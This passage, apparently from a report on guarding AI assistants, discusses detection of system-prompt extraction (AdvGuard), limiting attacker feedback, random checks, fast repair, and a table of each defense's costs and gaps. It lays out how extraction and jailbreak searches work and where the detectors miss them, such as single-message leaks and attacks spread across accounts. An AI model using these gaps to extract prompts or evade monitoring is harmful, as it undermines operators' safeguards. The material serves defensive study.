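Monitoring can also look for connections between messages that seem harmless on their own. A customer might ask about the assistant's refund guidelines, then ask how they define damage, then ask for the exact wording. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector that looks for this pattern.

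AdvGuard first checks each message by itself for obvious attacks. It then compares the message with earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar, if they are similar enough. Repeatedly rewording a request produces a growing group of linked messages. When a group becomes unusually large and closely connected, a small neural network uses the pattern of links to distinguish an attack from ordinary work, such as repeatedly editing a letter. If it detects an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

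In streams where one query in ten was an attack, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. It added about 33 milliseconds to each query. The researchers also used it to guard four open models against two automated attackers that revised their queries after each response. The attackers extracted the whole system prompt in at most 9% of cases.

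Real attacks are probably much rarer than one query in ten. If one query in 1,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would mean about 34 false alarms for each attack. AdvGuard raised no false alarms on several of the test streams, so the number would depend heavily on what a service's customers ask.

An attacker who knew the design could also avoid much of it. AdvGuard analyzes linked messages only once a group reaches 30, and this analysis doesn't cover attackers who cooperate across accounts. Until then, it relies on checking single messages. That check matters most, since about nine in ten of the leaks that Serpa and colleagues obtained took only one message. The shop's refund limit should hold even if the whole prompt leaks, so such a detector is most useful to the shop as a warning that someone is studying its assistant.

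### Less feedback, random checks and quick repairs

An attacker who can't see the result of an attempt learns less from it. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Kurakin and colleagues, attackers did better when they could learn from each verdict or read the model's reasoning.

Anthropic's two contests also gave participants different feedback. For most of the first contest, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. In the second, a public test, an automatic grader judged their answers as they worked. Sharma and colleagues note that a real attacker would have to follow the chatbot's instructions to find out whether they worked. The only universal jailbreak came from the public test, but the feedback may not have been the reason, because the questions and the number of participants also differed.

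Operators can hide scores and reasons, but attackers can still infer a block from a missing answer, and Davies and colleagues' search needed only that information. The shop could send every claim the same acknowledgement and announce all its decisions the next morning. The customer's ten-step search for the limit would then take ten days if she had to wait for each answer, but every honest customer would also have to wait overnight.

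With random checks, the operator has no fixed pattern to keep secret. Suppose the shop inspects a random tenth of small refund claims before paying. A dishonest customer who knows this still can't tell which of her claims the shop will inspect. If she makes ten false claims, the chance that the shop inspects none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But one honest customer in ten also has to send something back.

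Randomness is less helpful if the attacker faces no penalty for failed attempts. If a chatbot chooses between two guard models at random, a request that only one of them misses gets through half the time, so the attacker can simply send it again. Running both would block it every time. There is little evidence from real guardrails. Davies and colleagues didn't try their search on guard models with inconsistent verdicts, and DataSentinel's random key did not stop Nasr and colleagues.

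Fixing weaknesses quickly makes known attacks less useful. This may explain why published prompts failed in GAO's tests, but the investigators still got past all four chatbots' guardrails by adapting their requests.

Some repairs are quick. OpenAI fixed the software flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one day. Repairing a guard model without side effects is harder. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, blocked harmless coding requests more often.

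Written rules may speed up this kind of repair, because a developer can add a rule and generate new training examples. Sharma and colleagues also suggest investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and updating the classifiers when this reveals a weakness. But they left the classifiers unchanged throughout the public test, so the test didn't measure how much quick updates would have helped.

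### What each measure costs and leaves exposed

| Measure | Knowledge that becomes less useful | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment limits and damage records outside the chat | The system prompt and stories that satisfy it | Slower refunds and more work for staff | Claims below the limit, and facts missing from the records |
| Least privilege | How to trigger tools the current task doesn't need | Some lost functions and the work of writing rules | Misuse of the tools that remain |
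| CaMeL | How to word a hidden instruction | Fewer completed tasks, especially with weaker models | False data, lies by the user, and transfers between agents unless they separate instructions from data |
| Limits on what messages can contain | Which addresses the system trusts | Rejected messages and less flexible wording | Messages outside the check's reach |
| Lockdown Mode | How to make ChatGPT send data out through disabled features | Live browsing, Agent Mode and other functions | Routes the designers overlooked |
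| Constitutional Classifiers | Known jailbreaks and, in the successor, ways to disguise an answer | About 1% more computing and some false refusals | New jailbreaks, especially from long automated searches |
| Account-level monitoring | Search methods that need many failed attempts | Privacy, staff time and wrongful bans | Short searches, harmless-looking pieces and unlinked accounts |
| Detection of prompt extraction | How to recover a prompt through repeated rewording | False alarms that end honest sessions | Single-message leaks and attacks spread over several accounts |
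| Less feedback | How to improve an attempt by studying the last one | Slower or less helpful replies | Attacks that need only a visible block |
| Random inspections | Which claims usually escape inspection | Delays for some honest customers | Claims the shop doesn't inspect, and free retries |
| Fast repair | Published or shared attacks | Staff time and possible new false refusals | Attacks nobody has reported, and new variants |
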